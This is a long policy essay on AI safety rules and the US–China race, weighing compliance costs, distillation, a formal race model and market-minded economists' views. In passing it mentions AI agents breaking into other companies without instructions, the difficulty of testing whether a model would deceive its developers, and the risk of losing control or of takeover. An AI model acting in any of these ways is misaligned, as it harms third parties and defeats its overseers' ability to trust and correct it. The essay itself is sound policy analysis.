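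The evidence on implants probably applies best, because it concerns a few large suppliers and many small customers. Even if frontier laws exempt every start-up, a start-up that builds on someone else's model will suffer if the developer delays the model or withdraws it from a risky market. The cost-share table doesn't include that loss.

Better evidence about AI itself will be hard to get. Peltzman could count dozens of new drugs a year, yet economists can still reasonably doubt his projection. A study of SB 53's effect on new models would have only a handful of developers to examine. The law covers most of them, so there would be almost no comparison group, and a single unusually good model could change the result.

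Such studies are also likely to miss the main benefit of a rule against catastrophes. Suppose a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year without the rule, and the rule removes that risk entirely. Even without the rule, there is about a 90% chance that ten years would pass without a disaster. If they did, an economist comparing a country that had the rule with one that didn't would record the rule's costs but none of its benefits, even if the rule was worth having.

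## Whether safety rules would cost the United States its lead over China

Someone can accept that targeted safety rules would cost large AI developers little and still oppose them, because China might profit from even a small delay. Trump gave that reason for rejecting Amodei's call for pacing. The argument runs roughly like this:

1. Whichever country leads in AI will have decisive power over the others.
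2. China won't slow down if the United States does.
3. Safety rules would slow American developers by enough to matter.
4. So safety rules are dangerous, even if they make American AI safer.

Some technology executives have argued this for years. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, bought a full-page advertisement the day after Trump's 2025 inauguration to tell him that "America Must Win the AI War". Safety-focused people make part of the argument too. In an interview with ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, Amodei called the warning that China would jump ahead if America slowed itself down "absolutely correct".

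### How much a lead is worth

Scott Alexander doubts that which country leads in AI will matter much if AI is an ordinary transformative technology. In *Most Technologies Aren't Races*, on Astral Codex Ten, he gives the example of electricity. Thomas Edison got rich, but the balance of power didn't change, and every developed country now has electricity.

In *Response to Tyler Cowen on AI risk*, Aschenbrenner imagines AI that does the work of 100 million of the world's best researchers and could design weapons as easily as medicines. He thinks whoever dominates AI might then dominate the world, so the United States must beat China.

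Even in that case, a lead of a few months might not be decisive. A reader of Rohit Krishnan's reply to Alexander in Strange Loop Canon pointed out that if AI starts improving itself, the developer whose AI improves fastest may eventually win, even if another started first. The exception is a leader who can keep others out, for example by buying up all the chips.

Losing control of AI would be worse the more powerful it is. People who want to win the race with China because they expect AI to be the most powerful weapon ever made therefore have an unusually strong reason to care whether it can be controlled.

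### How far behind China is

Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. In April 2026 the US government's testing centre, CAISI, put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, about eight months behind.

Then in July the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the race had changed overnight. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one firm's index at first but had dropped to ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). By late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on that index, against 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may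 fall behind* notes that the firm had recently changed its tests in a way that slightly hurt Chinese models.

Caixin Global (2026) reported Stanford's finding that the scores of the best American and Chinese models were only 2.7% apart. That difference doesn't show how much time separates the models, and scores bunch together once a test becomes easy for every leading model.

*Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by scaling01, explains that estimates of China's lag in months can be backward-looking or forward-looking. "Seven months behind" usually means that American models reached China's present level seven months ago. China might need more or less time than that to reach today's American level, depending on its chips and talent.

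ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives the most detailed recent estimate, which puts China six to seven months behind the United States by release date. The true US lead may be about two months longer, because American companies often keep their best models private for months while Chinese companies tend to rush theirs out.

### Whether China would slow down too

Chinese developers build partly on American developers' work, so an American slowdown could slow them too. One way they do this is distillation, which Toner (2026) described to the Senate as prompting one model to produce training data for another. Anthropic reported that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its models.

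The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that the top American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which should give them a lead of about 13 months. It estimates that Chinese companies win back about 6.5 of those months through distillation, which means training their models on the outputs of American ones. If American companies held each new model back for longer before release, Chinese companies would have to wait longer to copy it, and ChinaTalk concludes that the gap might not shrink.

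*Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that data from American models gives Chinese companies a useful start in teaching their own models to reason, but is not the main source of their progress. If that is right, Chinese developers would keep most of their speed without that data. They might still struggle to pull ahead because, as Epoch AI points out, copying helps a company catch up but not overtake.

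OpenAI and Anthropic now hide their models' full reasoning from users, which partly tests whether limiting distillation widens the US lead. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that hiding the reasoning has cut the data distillers collect by 90–99%. Tom's Hardware reports that the lead may grow to nine months. However, the US government made it harder for Chinese companies to rent chips abroad at about the same time, so a wider lead wouldn't show which measure had worked.

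China also regulates AI heavily. Hyams lists rules to protect children, restrictions on deepfakes and a court ruling that companies can't replace workers with AI. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, argued that AI threatens the party's rule and called for more control. But these measures are weak evidence that China would slow its frontier developers to prevent a catastrophe, because a rule about deepfakes, for example, doesn't limit how powerful a model can be.

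### Alexander and Krishnan on the 2%

Alexander bases his estimate that safety rules would add 1–2% to training costs on the budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test AI models. In Astral Codex Ten, he puts those budgets at about $5 million and $15 million a year, and supposes that a big company might have to spend $25 million to do the same work. That is 0.1% of the cost of a $25 billion training run, and he multiplies that share by ten to allow for complexity, staff and delay.

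When Krishnan objected that compliance slows a whole organisation, Alexander replied in the comments that his tenfold increase already covers the slowdown and that Krishnan was counting it twice. Krishnan accepted 1–2% as a reasonable insider's estimate of the extra cost, but thought Alexander was modelling friction as a tax, while he saw it as a limit on speed.

A 2% tax reduces a tenfold advantage in computing power once, to about 9.8-fold, while a developer that works 2% more slowly falls a little further behind every month.

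Krishnan also expects rules to grow, as they did in finance after 2008 and in aviation after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Events in the year since the exchange support this expectation, as Congress now has bills that would require approval before release, which Alexander's 1–2% figure did not cover. Alexander answers that modest rules could prevent the kind of disaster that leads lawmakers to pass rules in a panic.

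They also disagreed about the benefits. Krishnan asked Claude to assign probabilities to 1,024 possible futures, combining five factors such as China's speed in catching up, and concluded that the value of rules depends heavily on which future occurs. Alexander agreed that rules might be useless or slightly harmful in most of these futures, but thought they could prevent extinction in a few. He compared giving up the rules for a 1–2% gain in speed to "picking up pennies in front of a steamroller". Krishnan doubted that the proposed rules would prevent extinction. Another commenter noted that leading companies already do most of what Alexander wanted, which would reduce both the burden of the rules and their added benefit.

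### The cost in months

If American development runs 2% slower for two years while China continues at full speed, the lead shrinks by

0.02 × 24 months = 0.48 months

or about two weeks. To use up a seven-month lead in two years, rules would have to slow American companies by 29%.

Waiting periods cause much longer delays. In November 2026 Amodei proposed that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Each wait would delay the next model by two to three months if work on it stopped completely.

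Figures from the Institute for Progress allow a comparison with chip exports. If 16 times the computing power is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth about 3.25 months. Alexander cites the think tank's forecast that in 2026 the United States would add 10 times as much computing power as China if smuggling continued, 31 times as much without smuggling, and only about 1.7 times as much if it sold China advanced chips freely.

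| Change | Effect on the US lead |
|---|---|
| Computing costs rise by 2% | Lose 3 days |
| Development is 2% slower for two years | Lose half a month |
| Development is 10% slower for two years | Lose 2.4 months |
| One wait of 60–90 days | Lose 2–3 months |
| Four such waits | Lose 8–12 months |
| Chip sales cut the computing advantage from 10 times to 1.7 times | Lose 8 months |
| An end to smuggling raises it from 10 times to 31 times | Gain 5 months |

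The chip figures are rough, and the full effects would take several years to appear because the forecast covers only the chips each country adds in one year. Still, stopping smuggling could gain about ten times as much time as a 2% slowdown would lose.

The table therefore supports Alexander on disclosure and testing, but not on every safety rule. Four full waits in two years could use up the whole lead. The loss would probably be smaller in practice, because a company could keep working with its older models, and China might lose time too. It would also depend on whether the company sold the new model to the public during the wait, since Chinese developers could then learn from it while the company couldn't use it for research.

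Alexander argues that some opponents of safety rules are inconsistent. David Sacks opposed the rules because of China but also worked to loosen controls on chip exports. Defenders of exports say selling chips discourages China from making its own. So far the controls don't seem to have produced a strong competitor, since an analysis reported by The Decoder puts Huawei's total computing capacity at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027.

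Chhabra (2025), an Anthropic executive, told the Senate that of the factors governments could control, access to chips mattered most to the gap with China. Anthropic has a commercial interest in holding back Chinese rivals, so its support for chip controls deserves some suspicion. But an analysis from the Council on Foreign Relations similarly concludes that America probably can't stop distillation completely and should cut off China's access to American computing power.

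It is harder to say how much of its lead the United States could safely lose. When Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, asked people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks fears about China's other strengths keep changing how large a lead seems sufficient. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but electricity can't replace the advanced chips China lacks. Of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025.

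### A model of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) describe a race in which each developer has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. A developer's speed is *c* − *s*, and the fastest wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s* and otherwise succeeds, whatever safety levels the losers chose.

A developer values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 1, the developer considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

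Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by Δ. To win, the runner-up must choose a safety level more than Δ below the leader's. Winning is then worth slightly less than *s* − Δ to it, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). It stops trying to win when these are equal, which happens when the leader's safety is

s = Δ ÷ e

up to a maximum of 1. A large lead or low enmity lets the leader be careful.

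More rivals usually make the race more dangerous, because the top two are likely to be closer in capability. If *e* is 1 and capabilities are spread evenly at random between 0 and 1, the chance of disaster is 67% with two developers and 83% with five. If no developer knows anyone's capability, including its own, the figures are 50% and 80%. Armstrong and colleagues found that more rivals can reduce the danger when developers know only their own capabilities and skill matters much more than risk-taking, because a weak, reckless developer is then less likely to win.

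The paper doesn't cover a national law, but one is easy to add. For example, two American companies might have capabilities of 1 and 0.95, and a Chinese company 0.6, with *e* equal to 1.

| Rule | Winner | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| None | American | 95% |
| American companies must have safety of 0.4 | American | 60% |
| American companies must have safety of 0.7 | Chinese | 70% |
| All three must have safety of 1 | American | 0% |

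Without a rule, the American companies race each other, and one can win only by taking almost no safety precautions. Requiring a safety level of 0.4 ends that race and uses up exactly the American lead over China. Requiring 0.7 is too strict, because the Chinese company can then win by cutting its own safety level to just under 0.3. Disaster is still less likely than with no rule, but an American who thinks a Chinese victory would be as bad as a disaster would prefer no rule.

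AI development has no single finish line, and some precautions barely slow it. But the example does resemble the industry in that American developers faced the strongest competition from one another, and a US law could bind them all. In late November 2026, OpenAI, Google and Meta all ranked between Anthropic and the best Chinese model. The example also shows why Amodei wants chip controls along with pacing, since a longer lead over China would allow a stricter rule.

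### When rivalry is a reason for safety rules

Theft of a model could erase much of the lead at once. Alexander points out that California's SB 53 makes developers report how they protect their models' weights, and that a data centre secure enough to contain a hostile AI would also help keep out Chinese spies. If theft would erase the full seven-month lead, security rules that slow development by 2% for two years are worthwhile if they lower the chance of theft by about seven percentage points.

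Krishnan replied in Strange Loop Canon that companies already protect their weights carefully and that Chinese progress didn't seem to depend on stealing them. Better protection for weights also wouldn't stop distillation, which needs only access to the model. The Jamestown Foundation found that researchers linked to China's army and defence industry had done much of the published Chinese research on how to distil models without being caught.

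Military rivalry is another reason for caution. Aschenbrenner recalls Cold War false alarms in which stray geese nearly set off nuclear warning systems, and he wants reliable command over AI for the same reason governments want it over nuclear weapons. An army gains little from the best AI if it can't trust the AI to follow orders. Aschenbrenner preferred voluntary agreements to regulation when he wrote this, but his argument would support compulsory testing if companies refused to cooperate.

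An agreement with Beijing would solve the problem that a US law binds only one side. Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, arranged to discuss AI at the White House in late September 2026, with the heads of the biggest AI companies present. Aschenbrenner is pessimistic about agreements to halt AI. He argues that arms control is stable when cheating brings little advantage, as when both superpowers kept thousands of nuclear weapons. But he thinks AI improves so quickly that a country that broke a halt could soon overtake everyone else.

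Smith argues that China has to be "properly scared" of AI. The race model shows why goodwill might not be enough. Suppose China's enmity falls to 0.5 and American companies must meet a safety level of 0.7. Winning with a safety level of 0.3 is worth 0.3 to China, while an American success is worth 0.7 × 0.5, or 0.35, so China holds back. But if China believes the chance of disaster is half what it really is, winning seems worth 0.65 and an American success 0.425, so it races.

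Alexander thinks China's own advocates of AI safety would have more influence if America took the danger seriously. Alarming results from a Chinese company's own model might persuade Beijing more than an American warning, which Beijing could dismiss as a trick to keep China behind. Such results may come soon. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports that in June 2026 a co-founder of the Chinese company Z.ai predicted that China would have a model as capable as Mythos before the end of the year.

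## Economists and libertarians who support AI safety rules

Someone who accepts that modest safety rules wouldn't give China the lead may still hesitate to support them. Economists and libertarians who like new technology often argue against restrictions on housing, medicine and energy. Making an exception for AI might look inconsistent, and might help people who want restrictions on everything else.

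### One dial or many?

In *The Dial of Progress* (2023), the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz asked why Tyler Cowen and Marc Andreessen, both of whom he respects, had answered warnings about AI with arguments he found surprisingly weak. His theory was that they think society has a single dial controlling how freely people can build anything, from houses and power stations to AI models. On this view, it would be best to guard against extinction while encouraging every other technology, but public debate can't handle exceptions, so anyone who warns about AI turns the dial down for everything.

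Even a small effect could matter. Suppose an AI safety rule, considered alone, would bring a net benefit of $2 billion a year. The American economy produces roughly $30 trillion a year, so the rule would do more harm than good if campaigning for it strengthened the opponents of technology enough to cut output by 0.007%. Nobody could detect such a small change in the statistics, so the objection is hard to refute, and the people who believe it can't show that it's true.

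Mowshowitz took much of his evidence from the Covid-19 pandemic, when people mostly argued over whether to do more or less. In March 2020 the economist Robin Hanson suggested letting small groups deliberately catch the virus in isolation. Cowen replied that governments can send only blunt messages, so the proposal would amount to letting the virus spread. Yet advice on masks, surfaces and outdoor meetings improved, which Mowshowitz credits to people who kept supporting the sensible version of a policy while opposing the foolish one.

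American aviation is a better counterexample. In 1978, Congress began to let airlines set their own fares and routes. It later abolished the board that had controlled them, but kept the agency that regulates safety. Flying became cheaper without becoming more dangerous. If one industry can have less economic regulation and still have strict safety rules, voters and legislators can handle at least two kinds of regulation separately.

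One of Zvi's readers pointed out that most people already want controls on superweapons and don't think of superweapons as "progress". A law against helping people make nerve agents probably doesn't turn anyone against new housing. A broad agency for regulating "AI" might have more effect on attitudes to technology, so the objection that regulation turns people against progress is stronger against general AI rules than against targeted ones.

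Refusing to discuss any rules also leaves people who dislike technology to write them. Mowshowitz proposed a deal in which people worried about extinction would campaign harder for housing, energy and science, and advocates of progress would help with narrow safety measures, at least in private. He also said that if he controlled how much progress society pursued, he would increase it as far as was practical, even if that included AI, because a prosperous and confident society would make better decisions about AI.

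The obvious objection to the single dial is that people can judge technologies one by one. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, answers that AI is a special case because AI that can replace human labour would become the source of nearly all growth. The essay argues that pausing it would therefore be like pausing electricity in 1880.

This is a good argument against a long pause, but a technology can be essential to growth and still need safety rules. American engineers and insurers agreed on a national electrical wiring code in 1897, and electrification continued.

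### Four exceptions

Dean Ball distinguishes most sharply between rules against catastrophe and AI regulation in general. According to Persuasion, he was the main staff author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. He calls himself a libertarian in most of the ways that matter for policy. In Hyperdimensional, he rejects laws on algorithmic discrimination, addictive algorithms and algorithmic pricing. He also opposes pauses, bans and taxes meant to protect jobs, and would abolish whole areas of law that hold back robots and self-driving cars.

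His exception is for catastrophes that people cause by misusing AI, such as an attack on hospitals or power plants. He gives four reasons:

1. Mass death and destruction are very bad.
2. Protecting people from attack is a main reason for having a state at all.
3. The damage could far exceed what the company responsible is worth, so the market gives it too little reason to prevent the attack.
4. The government will intervene anyway, and an early, limited role may stop it from taking over.

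The second reason matters most for the charge of inconsistency, because even libertarians who want a minimal state usually want it to provide defence. Deterrence works badly against an attacker who is anonymous, abroad or willing to die, and the case for controlling the tool grows with the damage one such person can do. This is a reply to the objection a libertarian could make, that defence justifies punishing the attacker but not the company that made the tool, which is how the law treats a kitchen knife.

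Ball's last reason is Cowen's argument that modest rules serve as insurance, which does not depend on how dangerous AI is. Ball would put private institutions between the state and developers, partly to restrain the state.

Ball also excludes existential risk, by which he means an AI that itself wants to kill or enslave people. This exclusion is harder to defend on economic grounds, because $5 trillion of damage by an AI agent would leave its developer just as insolvent whether the agent acted on its own or on a criminal's orders. Ball wrote this in May 2026, two months before OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into other companies without being told to.

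The economics writer Noah Smith is less opposed to regulation in general but similarly selective. In Noahpinion's *How I would regulate AI*, he warned that rules written before harms appear may well slow AI down and still miss the harm that eventually comes. He approved of the Biden administration's light approach, which relied mainly on required safety testing to protect against existential risk. He now calls AI a "very severe security threat" that demands action, and he considers a pathogen made with AI's help the most pressing danger. He doesn't think governments should try to direct AI for the sake of jobs.

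Vitalik Buterin advocates defensive acceleration, or d/acc, which means speeding up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as vaccines, air filters and secure software. Part of the appeal is that a better air filter protects people from a virus whether it came from an AI, a terrorist or an animal, without anyone having to restrict who may own a computer. Buterin distrusts any plan that gives one company or government control of the most powerful AI.

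In a January 2025 essay, though, he considered what to do if defence isn't enough. He would start with legal liability. If something stronger were needed, he would want governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. Large AI chips would need weekly authorisation from several international bodies, which would have to authorise all of the chips or none. This addresses a libertarian's fear about licensing, because officials couldn't switch off one company's chips to help its rival, although they could still threaten to switch off everyone's.

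Jason Crawford, who founded the Roots of Progress Institute to promote technological progress, is the hardest of the four to count as a supporter of rules. He calls his view "solutionism", which means admitting that a problem is real and expecting people to solve it, where an optimist might dismiss it and a pessimist might give up. In replies to readers at Roots of Progress, he calls the choice between "safetyism" and opposition to safety a false one. He admires the engineers who gave Three Mile Island its containment building, but he thinks it was a mistake to require officials to review and approve reactors, because the officials had no incentive to balance costs against benefits.

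Crawford wants the same sort of safety engineering for AI, but without an agency like the one that regulated nuclear power, and he opposes a pause. One reader objected that nobody can know in advance what the real safety problems will be. Another thought solutionism sounded like central planning, and Crawford answered that he didn't expect a central authority to produce the solutions. Utilities built containment buildings partly because regulators required them, so Crawford needs to explain why an AI developer would pay for similar protections when most of the benefit goes to strangers.

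There is less evidence about the views on AI rules of Alex Tabarrok, Cowen's co-author at Marginal Revolution (2026) and a long-standing critic of the FDA. Basharzad lists him among the signatories of *We Must Act Now*, the economists' statement of July 2026, but signing it doesn't commit him to any particular rule. His views on the Endangered Species Act are more informative. That month he praised a study in which his son Max estimates that each new listing under the act cuts annual housing permits by about 10% of an average place's total. Max Tabarrok concludes that the government should relax the act in areas that are already built up, where it blocks houses and protects little habitat, and Alex Tabarrok endorsed this change. Someone who favors such targeted changes could want strict rules for a few AI models and none for the rest, but this isn't enough evidence to say that Tabarrok does.

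### The dispute over "We Must Act Now"

The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham organised Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026) and released it on 13 July. The signatories say that AI may become radically more powerful within ten years, and that this could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. The risks they see include large-scale job losses, and the opportunities include major gains in living standards. They conclude that economists, policymakers and technology leaders must act now to understand the economics and to build "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" that would "steer AI in a direction that complements humans and benefits society".

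More than 200 people, including 16 Nobel laureates, had signed at the launch. Forbes (2026) soon counted close to 1,800 endorsers, and Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* put the total near 2,000 by the end of the week. Signatories ranged from Paul Krugman on the left to Cowen and the historian Niall Ferguson on the right. AI companies were also well represented, and The Standard names OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, and Google DeepMind's chief scientist, Jeff Dean.

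Axios attributes this breadth to the statement's short, vague text, which seems right. Mordecai Kurz, a Stanford economist who signed, told the newsletter *AI's economic reckoning* that the statement was too weak because it gave the government no principle to follow.

Daron Acemoglu refused to sign the first version and then helped the organisers revise it, according to his account quoted in Noahpinion. He "wholeheartedly" agreed with the ending about steering AI to complement people. He thinks companies that pursue artificial general intelligence are in effect trying to push humans out of meaningful work, and that governments should redirect them.

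Acemoglu and Brynjolfsson were unlikely allies, but they agreed that somebody should prepare. Lichtenberg (2026), in *We are driving in the fog*, recalls that Acemoglu had called much of the talk about AI and productivity "brainless", while Brynjolfsson was puzzled by Acemoglu's low forecasts.

Cowen's signature shows that he takes the possibility of a huge economic change seriously, but not that he wants governments to redirect AI, test models or slow development. Later in July, Marginal Revolution carried a passage about a giant medieval catapult, introduced by the question of whether England had a "pause" movement at the time. It also carried praise for Eli Dourado, a former State Department adviser, for arguing that countries use international agreements as leverage for unrelated aims and ignore any that become inconvenient. In March, Cowen had proposed moderate government interference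 with AI companies, but his reasons were safety and the fear of a government takeover, neither of which appears in the statement.

By September, Cowen was challenging people worried about AI risk to make predictions that an investor could use. Yglesias (2026) replied in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I* that safety-focused people had given him mostly optimistic investment advice, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia, and that it had paid off well.

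Market prices can provide some evidence of danger. In July Marginal Revolution cited a study of more than 14,000 listed firms, which found that share prices reflect exposure to cyberattacks and put the global cost of those attacks at around $1 trillion a year. If investors expected AI to make attacks much worse, the most exposed firms should lose value. But share prices reflect losses to shareholders, not harm to patients when a hospital loses its computers. They are an even poorer measure of extinction risk, because no investor would be alive to collect on a bet that it would happen.

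The best-known objection to the statement came from John Cochrane, an economist at the Hoover Institution. He was glad that no policymaker had steered the steam engine, and he thought the people who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. On a Cato Institute podcast two weeks later, he complained that the signatories had skipped the steps an economist usually takes before proposing a regulation, which are to identify a market failure, show how the regulation would correct it, and consider how the regulation itself might fail. He also found it odd to admit that nobody understands a technology's effects and then demand immediate action to direct them.

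Bryan Caplan, Cowen's colleague at George Mason University, said he favoured "guardrails for the people who build guardrails", according to The National. He was joking, but any rule for AI also needs limits on the officials who apply it.

Smith, in *Why I Didn't Sign the "We Must Act Now" Statement (Yet)*, accused the organisers of the politician's fallacy: we must do something, this is something, so we must do this. He worried that they might later add specific policies that the public would associate with everyone who signed. He also thought steering was a bad idea, and suspected that Acemoglu had supplied the line about it.

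Smith's main reason is that inventors can't predict whether a technology will replace workers or help them, so a committee that tried to pick the job-friendly kinds of AI would be guessing. James Watt couldn't have foreseen most uses of steam power in 1765. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, predicted that radiologists would soon be obsolete, but AI turned out to complement their skills, and their hiring and pay boomed.

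Cochrane and Smith also saw little sign of the job losses. When Smith wrote, employment rates for Americans aged 20–24 and 25–54 were about the same as before ChatGPT. Brynjolfsson has found a warning sign in more detailed data on 4.6 million workers, where employment of people aged 22–25 in the occupations most exposed to AI was shrinking by more than 4% a year. However, Lichtenberg reports that the results of five common measures of "exposure" differ, most of all for the jobs that seem most at risk.

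### Steering the economy and preventing catastrophe

The critics' case against steering is strong, but it barely applies to rules meant to prevent catastrophe. Smith makes this distinction himself, rejecting economic intervention and demanding action on security in the same paragraph. Losing a job to AI is a different kind of harm from losing a hospital to an AI-assisted attack, and economists have a standard explanation for the difference.

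Suppose a translator charges $100 for a document and could earn $60 doing other work in the same time. AI then does the job for $20. The translator loses $40 and the customer gains $80, so society gains $40. Economists call the translator's loss a pecuniary externality, which means it comes from a change in prices that also benefits someone else. The customer's gain is large enough to compensate her, so a government can help her without blocking the technology. By contrast, a criminal who spends $20 on an AI model and does $1 million of damage to a hospital creates no gain that could pay for the repairs.

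The translator's case does depend on her finding something else to do. If her time had no other use, she would lose $100 while the customer gained $80, and society would be $20 worse off. Acemoglu and Cochrane disagree about how often that will happen. Cochrane points to centuries of displaced workers who found new jobs. But Basharzad notes that even David Ricardo, one of the founders of free-market economics, thought machinery could seriously injure workers.

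Officials also need different knowledge to address the two kinds of harm. To steer AI towards good jobs, they would have to predict how millions of businesses will use it, which is the problem of scattered knowledge that Andreessen raises against central planners. To find out whether a model can break into a power station's computers, they need the model, a copy of the station's software and some skilled testers. That information exists, though officials may test the model badly.

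Cochrane advises governments to wait for evidence of unemployment before responding. That is reasonable, because unemployment figures appear every month and a government can extend benefits after people lose their jobs. He takes the same view of other dangers, arguing that early aeroplanes were dangerous but Orville Wright didn't need a regulator to tell him how to set the flaps. Like Barnett's argument from aeroplanes, though, this works only for accidents that society survives.

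The statement blurs these differences because it doesn't mention pathogens or cyberattacks, and "guardrails" could refer to almost anything. Cowen signed it alongside at least two people who, according to Cato podcast host Ryan Bourne, want companies to convince a regulator that a frontier model is safe before they release it. Truth on the Market's *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* (2026) warns that once people stop separating types of risk, any risk can justify sweeping oversight. People who support only targeted safety rules have a particular reason to separate the types, because otherwise they would lend their names to policies they oppose.

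### Conditions for supporting a rule

Cochrane's three steps can be turned into a test for when someone who trusts markets should make an exception. Let *H* be the harm a technology would be expected to do in a year if nobody took any precautions. Let *m* be the share of that harm that competition, lawsuits and ordinary learning would prevent without a new rule. Let *e* be the share of the remaining harm that the rule would prevent, and *C* everything the rule would cost, including delay, abuse of power and any damage to other technologies through the dial. The rule is worthwhile if

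H × (1 − m) × e > C

Suppose everyday misuse of AI and a rare catastrophe each have an expected harm of $10 billion a year. For the catastrophe, that could mean a 0.2% chance of $5 trillion in damage. Either rule would prevent 30% of the remaining harm and cost $1 billion. If markets and courts would prevent 90% of the everyday harm but only 20% of the catastrophic harm, the benefits are

- everyday misuse: $10 billion × 0.1 × 0.3 = $0.3 billion
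- catastrophe: $10 billion × 0.8 × 0.3 = $2.4 billion

The same person using the same formula should oppose the first rule and support the second. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that one person can consistently hold both positions. Trusting markets in general means believing that *m* is usually high and that *C* is usually higher than officials admit. It doesn't require believing this about every technology.

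Five conditions make an exception more likely to be justified.

1. The harm is large and falls on outsiders. People who buy a risky product can refuse it or demand a lower price, but bystanders can't.
2. The damage would exceed any firm's means. Otherwise the threat of a lawsuit does much of the work without a regulator.
3. The harm is irreversible. Markets are good at correcting mistakes, but only while there is still something to correct.
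4. Few actors are involved. A rule for five companies costs less to enforce and intrudes on fewer people than a rule for five million.
5. Somebody can measure the danger or the precaution. A regulator who can't tell a safe model from an unsafe one will add costs more or less at random.

The last two conditions only partly solve the problem of ignorant or self-interested officials. A rule that covers only a few firms may be cheap to enforce but also easy to capture, because a few companies can organise more easily than many. Measurement can also go wrong if officials count the pages of a safety plan because they can't assess its contents.

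Clear measurement would also help with Cochrane's strongest objection to licensing. He expects that officials who must approve a chatbot will start by asking it politically awkward questions, such as who won the 2020 election, and that approval will become a means of censorship. A published test of whether a model can design a pathogen gives officials less room to censor than a general power to decide whether it is "safe". But an official who can delay a release could still make other demands in private.

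The need for measurement partly supports Ball's exclusion of existential risk. Testers can check whether a model helps an unskilled person hack a bank, but checking whether it would deceive its developers is much harder, as Astra's testers found. Even when inspectors can't determine this, they can still check some precautions, such as whether a company has cut off its test environment from the internet.

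### Five test cases

A set of conditions designed for AI could easily be an excuse for a conclusion its authors had already reached. One way to check is to apply the conditions to other policies. Rules that market-minded people have good reason to oppose should fail, but some rules should still pass.

| Policy | Large harm to outsiders | Beyond a firm's means | Irreversible | Few actors | Measurable |
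|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing hairdressers | No | No | Rarely | No | Partly |
| Restricting genetically modified crops | No good evidence | Unlikely | Partly | Yes | Mostly |
| Restricting research that makes viruses more dangerous | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Algorithmic discrimination law | Rarely on that scale | Rarely | Rarely | No | Partly |
| Restricting release of weights that could help cause a pandemic | Yes | Yes | Yes | Until release | Partly |

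Occupational licensing is the easiest case. About a fifth of American workers need a licence for their jobs. A bad haircut mainly hurts the customer, who can complain, refuse to pay or go elsewhere. A state can measure a hairdresser's hours of training, but those hours aren't a measure of safety. Licences for airline pilots do better on most of the conditions, since a crash can kill hundreds of passengers and people on the ground, so the test doesn't rule out every licence.

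Genetically modified crops are a harder case. Cochrane cites them as an example of vague fears depriving Europe of a technology for a generation, and he blames similar campaigns for keeping vitamin-enriched rice from children in poor countries. Yet a few large companies develop most of the seeds, and a gene that spreads into wild plants might be impossible to recall. For that reason, Taleb and his colleagues include these crops among the few things they would restrict under their precautionary principle.

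The case for a ban fails mainly because there is little evidence of large harm. A 2016 review by the US National Academies of Sciences found no sound evidence that food from the existing crops was less safe than other food. An imaginable disaster is therefore not enough to satisfy the first condition. Supporters of AI rules have to meet the same standard. They can do so more easily for cyberattacks, where testers have watched models carry out the steps, than for an AI takeover.

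Some scientists make viruses more contagious or more deadly to study them. Suppose one such programme has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of starting a pandemic that would kill 10 million people. Its expected toll is 1,000 deaths a year, which at $10 million a life is a cost of $10 billion a year. If the pandemic happened, no laboratory could pay for the damage and courts could not reverse it. The research would have to produce enormous benefits to be worth that risk.

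The US government paused funding for some of this research between 2014 and 2017. The research is hard to define because scientists can't always predict what a change to a virus will do, so measurement is the weakest part of the case for a rule. The other conditions all favour a rule. Mowshowitz, who wants faster progress in almost every area, gives this research as an example of where he might want restraint.

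Algorithmic discrimination law does badly on most of the conditions. As with other everyday harms, lawsuits and existing civil rights law can address much of the harm. A new law could also cover a great many businesses, since any that use software to choose staff might have to comply. Part of the problem is measurable, though. American agencies have long treated it as a warning sign if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of another's, as when a program selects 30% of the men who apply and 21% of the women.

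The argument for special rules against catastrophe doesn't apply to discrimination, though discrimination is still unacceptable and existing civil rights law is still needed. That law has one real gap, since applicants who don't know that a program rejected them can't sue. A narrow duty to tell them would address that at much less cost than a general duty to assess every algorithm.

Market-minded people disagree about open weights more than about any of the other cases. In Instapundit, James Pethokoukis describes open models and those near the frontier as "engines of competition and diffusion". He starts by assuming that super-advanced AI isn't near, which he says five out of six AI technologists forecast in one survey. Someone who expects it sooner could agree with his economics and still oppose releasing a particular model.

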